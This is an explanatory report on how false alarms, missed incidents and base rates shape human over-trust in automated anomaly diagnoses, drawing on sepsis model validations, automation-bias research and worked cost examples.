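# Over-trust in automated anomaly diagnoses: how false alarms and missed incidents shape human oversight

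## What an automated diagnosis is and how it can be wrong

An automated anomaly diagnosis is a computer system's output that marks a case as abnormal and states what is wrong with it. The case may be a patient, a bank account or a power line. Hospitals, banks, grid operators and process plants collect far more data than their staff can read, so they use such systems. This report considers systems whose output goes to a person, the analyst, who decides what to do and answers for the result. The analyst may be a nurse, a physician, a bank investigator, a security analyst or a control-room operator.

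Over-trust means relying on a system's output more than its accuracy in that kind of case warrants. Distinguishing over-trust from sensible use requires knowing how the system produces its output and how often that output is wrong.

### From a record to an action

The system takes the data on a case, either sensor readings or entries in a record, and turns it into a score that rises as the case looks less normal. When the score passes a threshold that somebody chose beforehand, the system raises an alert. Many systems attach a diagnosis to the alert. The analyst reads the alert and any diagnosis, may check them against other evidence, then decides and acts.

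- On a hospital ward, software combines pulse, blood pressure and temperature into a risk score, the score passes the threshold, the screen shows "possible sepsis", and a physician examines the patient and orders antibiotics.
- In a bank, software flags a run of cash deposits as probable structuring (splitting deposits to stay under a reporting limit), and an investigator reads the customer's file and decides whether to report it.
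- In a control room, a pressure reading leaves its normal range, an alarm sounds with the message "feed pump failure", and an operator checks the pump and starts the spare.

US bank regulators have written down their version of this chain. FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, part of the manual that examiners use to judge banks under the Bank Secrecy Act, lists five components: the alert, the handling of alerts, the decision whether to file a suspicious activity report, the filing, and continued monitoring of the same activity. The alert starts the inquiry, and most of the work comes after it. FFIEC also accepts that no bank can detect and report every illicit transaction. In one of its examples, a bank's filter flags only cash transactions above $10,000 in a day. The filter misses people who structure their deposits, because they often stay slightly below that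 threshold.

### An alert and a diagnosis are separate claims

An alert is a claim that something is wrong. A diagnosis adds a claim about what is wrong, which can be false even when the alert is correct.

To raise a good alert, a system has to distinguish abnormal cases from normal ones, and a detailed model of normal cases may be enough for that. A good diagnosis also requires distinguishing between kinds of abnormal cases, using examples of each cause or a model of how each cause appears in the data. Because incidents are rare and some causes are rarer still, the system usually has less data for diagnosis than for detection. Different causes also produce similar signs. Internal bleeding and sepsis, for example, can both cause a racing pulse and low blood pressure. If the system correctly flags a bleeding patient but misdiagnoses the problem as sepsis, a physician who follows the diagnosis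 will order antibiotics while the bleeding continues.

A wrong diagnosis can be harder to catch than a false alarm. A false alarm usually ends when a nurse checks the patient and finds that they look well. But if the patient is plainly ill and the alert gives the wrong diagnosis, the nurse can easily take the illness as confirmation that the diagnosis is right too.

### Counting the outcomes

Setting aside the diagnosis, each case has four possible outcomes, because it either is or isn't a real incident and the system either does or doesn't raise an alert. In an invented example, a system screens 10,000 cases a week, of which 100 are real incidents. It flags 80% of the incidents and 5% of the normal cases.

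| Invented example, one week | Real incident | No incident | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alert | 80 true alerts | 495 false alarms | 575 |
| No alert | 20 misses | 9,405 correct silences | 9,425 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Five measures follow from the table.

| Measure | Meaning | Calculation | Value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base rate | Share of all cases that are real incidents | 100 / 10,000 | 1% |
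| Sensitivity | Share of real incidents that get an alert | 80 / 100 | 80% |
| Specificity | Share of normal cases that get no alert | 9,405 / 9,900 | 95% |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | Share of alerts that are real incidents | 80 / 575 | about 14% |
| Negative predictive value (NPV) | Share of unflagged cases that are normal | 9,405 / 9,425 | about 99.8% |

Sensitivity and specificity run down the columns of the first table. They describe how the system behaves when the truth about the case is already known. PPV and NPV run along the rows, and they describe the analyst's position, since an analyst sees an alert or a silence and has to work out the truth. The base rate connects the two pairs. Writing *b* for the base rate, *Se* for sensitivity and *Sp* for specificity:

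PPV = (*Se* × *b*) / (*Se* × *b* + (1 − *Sp*) × (1 − *b*))

NPV = (*Sp* × (1 − *b*)) / (*Sp* × (1 − *b*) + (1 − *Se*) × *b*)

In the invented example, about six in seven alerts are false, although people who hear "80% sensitivity, 95% specificity" tend to expect most alerts to be real. The system wrongly flags only 5% of normal cases, but there are 9,900 of those, so it raises 495 false alerts. It raises only 80 correct ones, because there are just 100 incidents to detect. With the same system, the PPV rises to 64% where 10% of cases are incidents and drops below 2% where only one case in a thousand is.

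Unlike its alerts, the invented system's silences look almost perfect, even though it misses 20 of every 100 incidents. An analyst who opened unflagged cases at random would go through about 470 for each missed incident she found. The NPV is this high mostly because incidents are rare. If the system never raised an alert, 99% of unflagged cases would still be normal, because 9,900 of the 10,000 cases are normal. When the system is working, the figure is 99.8%. The chance that an unflagged case is an incident therefore falls from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 470, which is a real gain, but no analyst could notice it from day to day. Overall accuracy is an even worse guide, because the working system classifies 94.85% of cases correctly, while one that never raised an alert would classify 99% correctly.

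An analyst sees false alarms far more often than misses. She encounters hundreds of false alarms a week because checking an alarm usually reveals whether it is false, while a miss comes to light only if the harm later becomes visible and somebody traces it back.

Neither table records whether a diagnosis is correct. Every figure above would be the same whether 5 or 50 of the 80 true alerts named the wrong cause, so a supplier who quotes only sensitivity and specificity gives no information about how often the diagnoses are right.

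### Following the alert, following the silence

Researchers who study warning systems separate two responses. *Compliance* means acting as though there is an incident because the system raised an alert: the nurse hears the alarm and calls the physician. *Reliance* means acting as though all is well because the system is silent: the operator leaves the pressure displays unread because no alarm has sounded. PPV is the figure that should govern compliance, and NPV the figure that should govern reliance. (People's actual responses are less tidy, and experiments disagree about how far one kind of system error spills over into the other response.)

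An analyst who follows a false alarm or a wrong diagnosis makes a *commission error*, as when a physician treats a bleeding patient for sepsis because the system diagnosed it. An analyst who misses an incident because the system did not flag it makes an *omission error*.

The blackout of 14 August 2003, which cut power to fifty million people in the north-eastern United States and Canada, involved an omission error. The alarm software in the control room of FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, had stopped working. According to NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), the final report of the North American grid's reliability council, the operators received no new alarms after 14:14 and took more than 90 minutes to begin suspecting the alarm processor. As with the unplugged system in the invented example, they took the absence of alarms as a sign that all was well. The Los Angeles Times' *Task Force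 Reports on Failures Behind Blackout* recounts that they did not know three high-voltage lines had gone out of service after touching trees, and they took no action that might have contained the outage.

### When dependence is too much

*Automation bias* is the tendency to favour automated output over other available evidence. It leads people to miss events that the automation fails to report and to follow its incorrect instructions. In *Automation*, a report for NASA's Ames Research Center, Skitka tested for both errors in a laboratory experiment. She gave 80 students a simulated flying task with gauges to watch and a map to follow. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and gave instructions for responding. Those students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right. The aid failed to announce six of 100 events. Students with the aid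 missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18. The aid also gave six instructions that the gauges or map contradicted, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them.

The aided students nevertheless did better over the whole session, with about 89 correct responses out of 100 against 84 for the unaided students, even though the aid looked harmful on the six silent failures alone. Most of their dependence on the aid was justified, but it caused problems when a glance at a gauge would have shown something different.

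The students also underrated the aid, estimating that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%, yet they still missed much of what it missed. This is a good reason to define over-trust by what people do. Lee and See (2004), in their review *Trust in Automation*, use the word for an attitude, trust that exceeds the system's capabilities, and stress that other factors, such as workload, affect whether that attitude leads to behaviour. Alberdi and colleagues (2009) argue that even the term "over-reliance" can lead people to assume the wrong causes. Managers who hear it turn to training or new procedures, which address only some of the mechanisms behind the error. Attention is one likely mechanism. Parasuraman and Manzey's review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) gives it the central role and finds that people monitor automation poorly when manual tasks compete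 for their attention. Skitka's students had such a task, steering with a joystick throughout, although the aided group steered no better than the unaided group.

Dependence on a system is justified when it fits the system's accuracy in the kind of case at hand. In the invented example, an analyst who leaves the unflagged cases alone is probably behaving sensibly, since she would have to open about 470 to find one incident. If the cases were patients, though, a relative might tell her that an unflagged patient has become confused since lunch. If she answered that the monitor hadn't raised an alarm, she would be over-trusting it, because the figure of 1 in 470 describes unflagged patients as a group and provides very little information about one who has visibly changed.

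Lee and See use the term *functional specificity* for the idea that a person should trust particular functions of a system rather than the system as a whole. For example, a ward team may have good reason to act quickly on a system's alerts and still need to check its diagnoses every time.

*Alert fatigue* occurs when analysts receive so many alerts, most of them false or trivial, that they become desensitised and respond late or not at all. Before two Washington Metro trains collided in 2009, the control system was generating about 8,000 track-circuit alerts a week, and federal investigators concluded that this volume would have thoroughly desensitised the dispatchers. Alert fatigue and omission errors can both leave an incident unaddressed, and the same person could experience both in one shift, but in an omission error the analyst receives no warning and is reassured by its absence.

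Some discounting of alerts is reasonable. At a PPV of 14%, only about one alert in seven is real, so an analyst who expects each alert to be false will usually be right. Discounting becomes fatigue when she no longer looks at the evidence that would distinguish the real alert from the six false ones.

### Where the ideas came from

Psychologists and engineers had described most of these problems well before hospitals and banks used machine learning. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about process plants and flight decks, describes designers who regard the human operator as unreliable and automate as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designers could not automate and the job of monitoring the automation. That means judging whether the automation is working properly, even though the plant installed it because it does the work better than the operator.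 Bainbridge cites vigilance studies showing that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An alarm system therefore has to do the monitoring, but Bainbridge asks "who notices when the alarm system is not working properly". The operator is unlikely to notice, because operators stop monitoring effectively once the automation has run acceptably for a long time. Operators in FirstEnergy's control room missed such a failure twenty years later.

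In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley gave the two kinds of failure their usual names, *misuse* for relying on automation too much and *disuse* for neglecting it. They identified false alarms as a common cause of disuse, often because designers had balanced false alarms against misses without considering the base rate. In the same decade, Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka developed the idea of automation bias through experiments like the one above. Parasuraman and Manzey later combined that work with research on complacency and reported that both problems appear in experts as well as novices.

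The aids in that early research mostly produced a light, a tone or a short instruction. A newer system built on a language model can write a paragraph that names the cause, cites the readings behind it, ranks the alternatives and recommends a next step. *AI and the ironies of automation*, a software engineer's commentary, already applies Bainbridge's argument to AI agents that do office work under a human monitor. One reason to reopen the question for diagnoses is that general-purpose AI has "jagged" abilities, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in the second *International AI Safety Report*. Leading systems succeed at hard tasks and fail at some that look simpler, so an analyst cannot safely infer from an impressive answer on a difficult case that the next, easier one is right. Another reason is that wording can change the appeal of advice regardless of whether it is correct.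 In research that Lee and See review, computers that used phrases like "You should definitely do this" appealed more to dominant users, and gentler phrasing appealed more to submissive ones.

Neither finding measures how a fluent explanation affects an analyst's checking. Verification means checking the output against evidence that does not come from the system. A written explanation can feel like such evidence in a way that a flashing light does not, but it comes from the same source as the diagnosis it supports. Bainbridge thought that an operator who must monitor a computer's decisions in detail needs the computer to decide by methods and at a speed that the operator can follow. A written explanation appears to meet that condition, but it does so only if it accurately describes how the system reached its diagnosis, and an analyst cannot establish that by reading the explanation.

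## Checking the system's error rates where it will be used

A supplier's sensitivity and specificity figures describe the cases on which the supplier tested the system. The buyer's cases, equipment and record-keeping habits are different. *Local validation*, or domain validation, means measuring the errors again on the buyer's own cases before anyone acts on the output. The buyer defines what counts as an incident, runs the system with its output hidden from staff, and follows up both flagged and unflagged cases. It also calculates error rates for each site and group of cases, and has experts review the diagnoses.

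A system's performance where it is used can differ greatly from what its supplier reported. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled outside tests of prediction tools from Epic, a US supplier of hospital record systems. The tools separated high-risk from low-risk patients less well than Epic had reported, and the results varied widely between tests.

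### The same system at a lower base rate

Suppose a second site, where only 0.2% of the 10,000 weekly cases are incidents, starts using the hypothetical system, which flags 80% of incidents and 5% of normal cases.

| Invented example, one week | Base rate 1% | Base rate 0.2% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real incidents | 100 | 20 |
| True alerts | 80 | 16 |
| False alarms | 495 | 499 |
| Misses | 20 | 4 |
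| PPV | about 14% | about 3% |
| Unflagged cases per miss | about 470 | about 2,370 |

Analysts at the second site get nearly as many alerts as those at the first, 515 a week compared with 575, but only about one in 32 is real. Bringing the PPV back to 14% would require cutting false alarms from 499 a week to 99, which means a specificity of 99%.

This calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same at the new site, but they often don't. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026), Wong, Currey and colleagues tested the second version of the Epic Sepsis Model, which scores hospital patients' risk of sepsis every 15 minutes, in four US health systems. At each one they set the threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases, and specificity ranged from 83% to 96%. At the University of Michigan, where 4.1% of the patients in the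 analysis had sepsis, the PPV was 13%. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, where 1.8% did, it was 20%. Base rates alone would have given Michigan a much higher PPV than MetroHealth, but the model raised far more false alarms at Michigan. Wong and colleagues suspect that Michigan's patients were more complex, and that sepsis that begins in hospital is harder to predict than sepsis that patients arrive with. A buyer can use the formula for a rough estimate, but still has to measure the system's error rates at its own site.

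### Deciding what counts as an incident

Before counting errors, the buyer has to decide how to determine which cases were real. In a process plant, an engineer can often open the pump and look for a fault. Sepsis has no single decisive test, so researchers apply rules to the patient's record afterwards, and different rules give different results.

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, applied three such rules to the same 198,494 hospital visits at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group. During those visits, the second version of the Epic model ran in the background, and staff could not see its output. The table gives the model's AUROC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen septic patient above a randomly chosen patient without sepsis (0.5 is no better than chance). PPV and lead time are for the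 threshold that best balanced sensitivity against false alarms.

| Definition | Main use | Visits with sepsis | AUROC | PPV | Median lead time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sepsis-3 | Clinical research | 2.9% | 0.89 | 11.4% | 3.4 hours |
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reporting | 1.2% | 0.94 | 6.8% | 4.5 hours |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public-health surveillance | 2.0% | 0.85 | 5.9% | 1.4 hours |

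The PPV roughly halves between the first row and the last, although the model and the patients are the same. The model separates septic from non-septic patients best under SEP-1, but its PPV is lower there than under Sepsis-3 because fewer than half as many visits count as septic. The hospital had trained its copy of the model on Sepsis-3, so of the available tests, the one against Sepsis-3 favors the model most.

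The definition also determines when an incident starts, and therefore an alert's lead time. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read accounts of eight real sepsis cases and said when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time seven hours before the Sepsis-3 onset. An alert three hours before that onset would therefore come about four hours after the clinicians' average choice.

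This problem is harder for banks. A suspicious activity report records an investigator's suspicion and doesn't prove that the customer laundered money. If investigators mostly review accounts that the system flagged, a bank that treats filed reports as a record of who laundered money will find very few of the system's misses, however many there are.

When a test's correct answers come from expert judgement, the experts don't always agree. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (Gitau, 2026) discusses the counting of plasma cells in bone marrow, which helps diagnose myeloma, a blood cancer. Experienced haematologists classify borderline cells differently. If one person labels all the cells, the test measures agreement with that person, and a majority vote hides which cells were borderline. Gitau recommends at least publishing how often the labellers agreed, using a statistic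 such as Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance. Keeping each reviewer's answer also makes sense, because the buyer can then see whether the system's errors fall mainly on cases where the experts disagreed.

### Running the system silently

In a *silent trial*, the system scores live cases and stores its output while staff work as usual without seeing it. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes one for a model that uses ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys to predict which have an obstruction that will need surgery. On cases held back from the original data, the model's AUROC was 0.90. On the first 523 kidneys of the silent trial, it was 0.50, and at the chosen threshold the model flagged every kidney.

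The team first suspected a change in the patients, who were younger than before and had a different mix of left and right kidneys, but adjusting for age and side barely helped. Most of the problem came from the file format, because the training images were JPEGs and the new set included PNGs. Saving the new images as JPEGs raised the AUROC to about 0.85, and a retrained model scored above 0.9 on a second silent run of 711 kidneys. More testing on the old data would never have exposed this fault, and no clinician had acted on the model's output in the meantime.

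This arrangement is also called *shadow mode*. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* reports that an NHS team ran its system this way and used the results to choose settings and prepare the safety case. Among hospital groups that had introduced models to predict patients' deterioration, silent evaluations lasted two weeks to ten months, with an average of 4.4 months, according to *Systematic review and longitudinal analysis of implementing Artificial Intelligence*.

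For estimating error rates, the number of incidents matters more than the number of months. A measured sensitivity of 80% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way with 100 incidents, and about 17 with 20. The invented system collects 100 incidents in a week at the first site and in five weeks at the second. Estimating how often it misdiagnoses one rare cause would take far longer at either site.

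Patients whom the system correctly flags during a silent trial get no benefit from it, because staff don't see the alerts. Such a trial is also hard to arrange once the system is in use. Wong and colleagues would have liked to run both versions of the Epic model silently side by side, but their hospitals already depended on the alerts.

### Following up the cases with no alert

Reviewing alerts gives the PPV but doesn't measure how many incidents the system misses. Finding the misses by hand is slow. In the invented example with a 1% base rate, 20 misses lie among 9,425 unflagged cases, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain about two. The buyer would estimate sensitivity at 100% if the sample contained none, and at 68% if it contained four.

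An organisation does better to check the system against an outcome it records for every case, such as a later diagnosis or a breakdown, and to focus manual review on the cases where misses are most likely. These are usually unflagged cases that scored just below the threshold and cases that ended badly with no alert. If reviewers sample one group more heavily than another, they have to weight the counts to correct for this.

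Even a complete record can fail to show some of the system's misses. The Sepsis-3 rule, as Wong and colleagues applied it, counts a patient as septic only if staff ordered a culture and gave antibiotics. If the model and the physicians both miss a patient's sepsis, the model's failure to alert is counted as correct.

Excluding patients from an evaluation can also hide missed cases. Epic advises against using the second version's scores during a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, so Wong and colleagues left out patients who became septic in that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. The threshold there caught 60% of the remaining cases, or about 42% of all sepsis cases.

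### How alerts and treatment distort the count

Once staff can see the alerts, their responses change the data. A physician who gets a sepsis alert may order cultures and antibiotics as a precaution, and because those orders are part of the definition of sepsis, a false alarm can be recorded as a true one. *Assessing Risk in Implementing New Artificial Intelligence Triage Tools* (Nord-Bronzyk, Savulescu and colleagues, 2025) raises the same concern about emergency triage and supports a six-month silent trial for a risk score developed in Singapore. Wong and colleagues collected their data with alerts switched on and acknowledge that this may have made the model look more accurate, but note that sepsis rates stayed at their historical level after the new version was introduced. Dutta and colleagues, whose staff never saw the scores, measured a PPV of 20% at the same 60% sensitivity, within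 the 13% to 26% range that Wong and colleagues found. The hospitals differ, but the agreement suggests that any inflation was modest.

Staff may also have recognised the incident before the alert, which then counts as correct but gives them no new information. This was a serious weakness of the first Epic model. Dutta and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation in which its AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than chance, when researchers counted only scores from before treatment began. The second version did better. Wong and colleagues took the first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test as the sign that staff suspected sepsis, and counting only earlier scores lowered AUROC by at most 0.03 at any site. Under Sepsis-3, Dutta and colleagues found no loss when they counted only scores from before cultures or antibiotics, but AUROC dropped from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted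 only those from before the first lactate order. A validation should therefore record the earliest sign that staff suspected an incident, and report separately the alerts that came before it.

Preventing incidents distorts the count in the opposite direction. If an alert leads staff to prevent an incident, the record shows an alert with no incident, which looks like a false alarm. In the invented example at a 1% base rate, suppose staff prevent 40 of the 80 incidents that the system flags. The record then shows 40 incidents among 575 alerts, a PPV of 7% instead of 14%, and sensitivity appears to fall from 80% to 67%. The NPV does not change, because nobody acted on the unflagged cases.

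Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, work out a correction:

True PPV = observed PPV + (share of all cases averted / share of all cases flagged)

In the invented example that is 7% + (0.4% / 5.75%), or about 14%. The difficult term is the share averted, because nobody observes an incident that did not happen. Ansari and colleagues estimate it from treatment:

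Share averted = (*E*₁ × *T*₁) − (*E*₀ × *T*₀)

Here *T* is the share of patients treated, *E* is the average amount by which treatment lowers their risk, and the subscripts 0 and 1 mean before and after launch. In their simulations, the corrected figures closely tracked the true ones, while the uncorrected PPV was off by about 65% of its value when the treatment rate had risen by 16 percentage points. The method needs a reliable estimate of the treatment's effect, and it covers only systems that make one yes-or-no prediction per case, unlike the Epic model, which makes a new one every 15 minutes.

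A silent trial stops alerts from creating labels or preventing incidents. It does not account for incidents that staff recognised first, and ordinary care may still prevent some incidents that the system would have flagged.

### What repeated tests of one model found

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan found that it caught only a third of the patients with sepsis. One of them, quoted in the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, said Epic's own analysis wasn't wrong. Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, which the Michigan team thought too imprecise to be useful to hospitals or patients. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* covered 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments in 2023 and found a median lead time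 of zero minutes.

The second version came out in 2022, and hospitals can train it on their own records. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026), Tuttle, Maas and colleagues tested it without local training, in silent mode, on 31,951 hospital stays in the Tufts Medicine system near Boston.

| Test | Version | Sensitivity | PPV |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
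| University of Michigan, 2021 | 1 | 33% | 12% |
| *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (sepsis within six hours) | 1 | 15% | 8% |
| Wong and colleagues, four health systems | 2 | 60%, fixed in advance | 13% to 26% |
| Dutta and colleagues, Sepsis-3 | 2 | 82% | 11% |
| Tuttle and colleagues | 2 | 62% | 14.5% |

The rows use different thresholds and definitions, so they can't be used to rank the tests. Wong and colleagues provide the fairest comparison of the two versions because they ran both on the same patients. At 60% sensitivity, the first version's PPV ranged from 7% to 14%. At the same sensitivity, the newer version was clearly better, with a PPV of 13% to 26% depending on the site, but at least 74% of the patients it flagged did not have sepsis. A bank or grid operator can't apply these percentages to its own alerts, because PPV depends on the base rate and on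 how closely ordinary cases resemble real incidents.

Even for sepsis, the table understates the proportion of false alerts a nurse would see, because it counts each patient once while the model rescores patients all day. Tuttle and colleagues therefore also did an hourly count, taking each patient's highest score from the previous two hours and checking whether sepsis began within the next eight. The PPV fell from 14.5% to about 4%, or from six false alerts per true one to 24. Counting by patient had left out false alerts raised long before a septic patient's illness began. The per-patient PPV was also higher because half of the patients without sepsis left within about five hours, so they had little time to trigger a false alert.

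Hospitals often mute repeat alerts for several hours to reduce the burden on staff. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the hourly AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.53, close to chance. They attribute the drop to early false alerts silencing later, correct ones. A buyer who plans to mute alerts should validate the system with the muting rule switched on.

### Sites, subgroups and stated probabilities

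A system's average error rate can look acceptable even when the system fails a particular group. At the single threshold Tuttle and colleagues used, the model caught 67% of sepsis cases in patients over 69 but wrongly flagged about a third of those without sepsis. Among patients under 34, it wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of those without sepsis but missed about two-thirds of the sepsis cases. Accuracy also varies by place of care. For sepsis within the next eight hours, Dutta and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care, where nearly everyone's readings are abnormal.

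*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. The Epic model produces scores from 0 to 100 that look like percentages, but Dutta and colleagues warn that a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk. No more than half of the flagged patients had sepsis at any threshold. They report a calibration error of 0.05 under Sepsis-3, an average gap of about five percentage points between predicted and observed risk. That gap is larger than the share of visits that involved sepsis, which was only 2.9%. If a system displays a probability, the buyer should group local cases by stated probability and check what share of each group were real.

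### Reviewing the diagnoses

None of these figures measures whether the system's diagnoses are correct. To measure that, experts have to review the true alerts and decide what was wrong in each. They should write down their own diagnosis before they see the system's, since a reviewer who has already read "sepsis" may be more likely to diagnose it. If two experts review each case, the buyer can report how often they agreed.

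The buyer should then tabulate errors by cause. Gitau gives the example of a model that recognises typical plasma cells but fails on plasmablastic ones, which are most common in aggressive disease. If these cells are rare, the failure hardly affects the average error rate, even though these are the cases where correct classification matters most for treatment. The buyer should also record which wrong cause the system named, because calling a bleed "sepsis" sends the physician towards the wrong treatment, while confusing two infections that need the same antibiotic may do little harm.

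Systems built on language models can also leave out important findings that nobody asked about. For *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, Shin (2026) wrote 64 short radiology descriptions, each containing a lung nodule and a second, dangerous finding, such as a collapsed lung under pressure. When asked to report all significant findings, four models mentioned the dangerous one almost every time. When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o mentioned the dangerous finding in 8% of cases, GPT-4o mini in 9%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 53%. The two OpenAI models still completed the nodule work-up about nine times in ten.

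Shin also tried three larger models on 24 of the descriptions. GPT-5 never mentioned the second finding in its valid answers to the narrow instructions, Gemini 2.5 Pro mentioned it at most 9% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned it in 83% to 96% of cases. Size does not explain the pattern, and a buyer cannot assume that a stronger model will mention the second finding.

The omissions matter to a buyer even if the models were only following instructions, because a narrow instruction is a normal way to set up such a system. Shin argues that people miss things for the same reason, as when observers told to count basketball passes fail to notice a person in a gorilla suit. The size of the effect in real use is less certain, because the descriptions were artificial and two language models judged the answers. In a pilot on real chest X-rays, some omissions reappeared, but the judges disagreed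 too often for Shin to quantify them.

GPT-4o would pass a test in which every case contains only the problem that the system is supposed to look for. Some cases therefore need a second serious problem that the instructions don't mention. The buyer should run each of these cases with the exact instructions planned for use, then again with a request to report everything important. If the model reports the unmentioned problem only in the second run, the original instructions suppressed the finding, and rewording them may recover it. If the model misses the problem in both runs, it probably can't detect it.

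Shin also tested a fix in which a second model checked each description for omissions. It recovered every missing finding in 24 cases and raised a false alert on three of 24 others that had no second finding. If that rate held for the normal cases in the invented example, the second model would add about 1,200 false alerts a week to the system's 495. Three in 24 is a very rough estimate, compatible with true rates from about 3% to 32%, so the second model needs its own silent trial.

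## Estimating the cost of unnecessary action and of delayed response

A buyer can't decide how to set up a system from error rates alone, because some errors do more harm than others. At a 1% base rate, the invented system raises 495 false alarms a week and misses 20 incidents. That is far too few alerts if a false alarm takes a minute of somebody's time and a miss leads to a death, but far too many if a false alarm freezes a family's bank account and a miss is a $50 fraud. An organisation has to estimate the harm from both kinds of error, even roughly, before it can choose a threshold.

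### Listing the costs

| | Hospital ward | Bank or benefits agency | Pipeline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reviewing a false alarm | A nurse's or physician's time, taken from other patients | An investigator's time, while other alerts wait | An operator's attention, often during a busy startup |
| Acting on a false alarm or wrong diagnosis | Needless tests and drugs, an occupied intensive-care bed | A frozen account, a false accusation | A stopped line, late deliveries |
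| Responding late or not at all | Organ damage, death | More stolen or laundered money, more victims | A larger spill |

The organisation that runs the system pays for review (the top row), and its accountants can get the figure from the payroll. Most of the cost in the other two rows falls on patients, customers and neighbours. An estimate that covers only the organisation's own spending will therefore understate those two rows and make review look expensive by comparison.

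Some of these costs are reversible. A bank can unfreeze an account in minutes, but that won't restore the tenancy a customer lost when the rent payment failed. A pipeline operator can restart a line after a needless stop but can't undo the oil spill from a delayed one. When only one error is reversible, the estimate should give the irreversible one more weight than its immediate cost suggests.

The harm from a late response also varies with the length of the delay. Money may leave a compromised account at a steady rate, whereas a patient with sepsis may be stable for some hours and then deteriorate quickly. It helps to estimate the harm for response times that staff could achieve, such as within ten minutes, within an hour or on the next shift. If waiting an hour does almost no harm, the analyst can spend the hour on verification.

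### Reviewing a false alarm and acting on one

A false alarm usually costs little unless somebody acts on it. Suppose that in the invented example a review takes 20 minutes and costs $20, a needless action costs $1,000, and a missed incident costs $10,000. Suppose also that analysts recognise every real incident among the alerts but wrongly act on one in ten false alarms.

| Invented example, one week | Number | Cost of each | Total |
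| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reviewing true alerts | 80 | $20 | $1,600 |
| Reviewing false alarms | 495 | $20 | $9,900 |
| Acting on false alarms | about 50 | $1,000 | $50,000 |
| Missed incidents | 20 | $10,000 | $200,000 |

If the organisation dropped the review and acted on every alert, the 495 false alarms would cost $495,000 a week. Reviewing all the alerts costs $11,500 and prevents about $445,000 of needless action. These prices are made up, but a cheap check before an expensive action will nearly always pay for itself if it doesn't delay urgent cases too much.

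The $20 figure understates the cost of reviewing an alert when analysts are short of time. Reviewing 575 alerts a week takes about 190 hours, the work of nearly five full-time analysts. If the team can review only 400, the queue grows by 175 a week. After ten weeks, 1,750 alerts are waiting, about 240 of them real, and a new alert waits more than four weeks. The system has detected those 240 incidents, but the team responds to them late because false alarms are ahead of them in the queue.

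Even a short review interrupts other work. *Transforming clinical data into wisdom*, an article for nurse leaders, describes sepsis alerts that interrupt a nurse when the patient clearly isn't at risk. The nurse needs only seconds to dismiss such an alert, but she then has to find her place again in her earlier task.

### Sepsis alerts and the harm of needless treatment

A physician who acts on a false sepsis alert orders blood tests and often antibiotics. The tests cost money and cause some discomfort. Antibiotics can cause allergic reactions, kidney damage and serious gut infections, and each unnecessary course favours resistant bacteria, which harm later patients. But untreated sepsis can lead to organ failure and death within hours. The balance clearly favours early treatment for one very sick patient, but it is less clear for a whole ward when most alerts are false.

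Alerts get patients treated sooner. *An electronic warning system helps reduce the time to diagnosis of sepsis* describes a hospital that shortened the time from triage to diagnosis by sending alerts by telephone, and then again by sending them to nurses' mobile phones. Deaths fell over the same period, though a before-and-after comparison can't show that the alerts were responsible. The same paper cites earlier work in which an alert led to earlier antibiotics and more fluids, blood cultures and lactate tests. If staff responded that way to every alert from the second Epic model, at least 74% of the patients they treated would not have sepsis, based on the PPVs that Wong and colleagues measured.

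Adding up these harms one by one is difficult, but a randomised trial can measure the net effect. *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2024) tested a system that predicts deterioration from nurses' record-keeping. A worried nurse checks a patient more often than the rules require, writes more notes, or holds back a scheduled drug. CONCERN detects those patterns and updates a green, yellow or red score every hour.

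The trial randomly assigned 74 units in four hospitals, half to show the score and half to continue as usual. It ran for a year at each of two US health systems, between October 2020 and October 2022, and covered 60,893 hospital stays.

| Outcome | CONCERN | Usual care | Adjusted effect (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hospital stays | 33,024 | 27,869 | |
| Deaths | 181 | 265 | 36% lower risk (22% to 47%) |
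| Sepsis | 1,461 | 1,578 | 7.5% lower risk (1% to 14%) |
| Unplanned intensive-care transfers | 505 | 377 | 25% higher risk (9% to 43%) |
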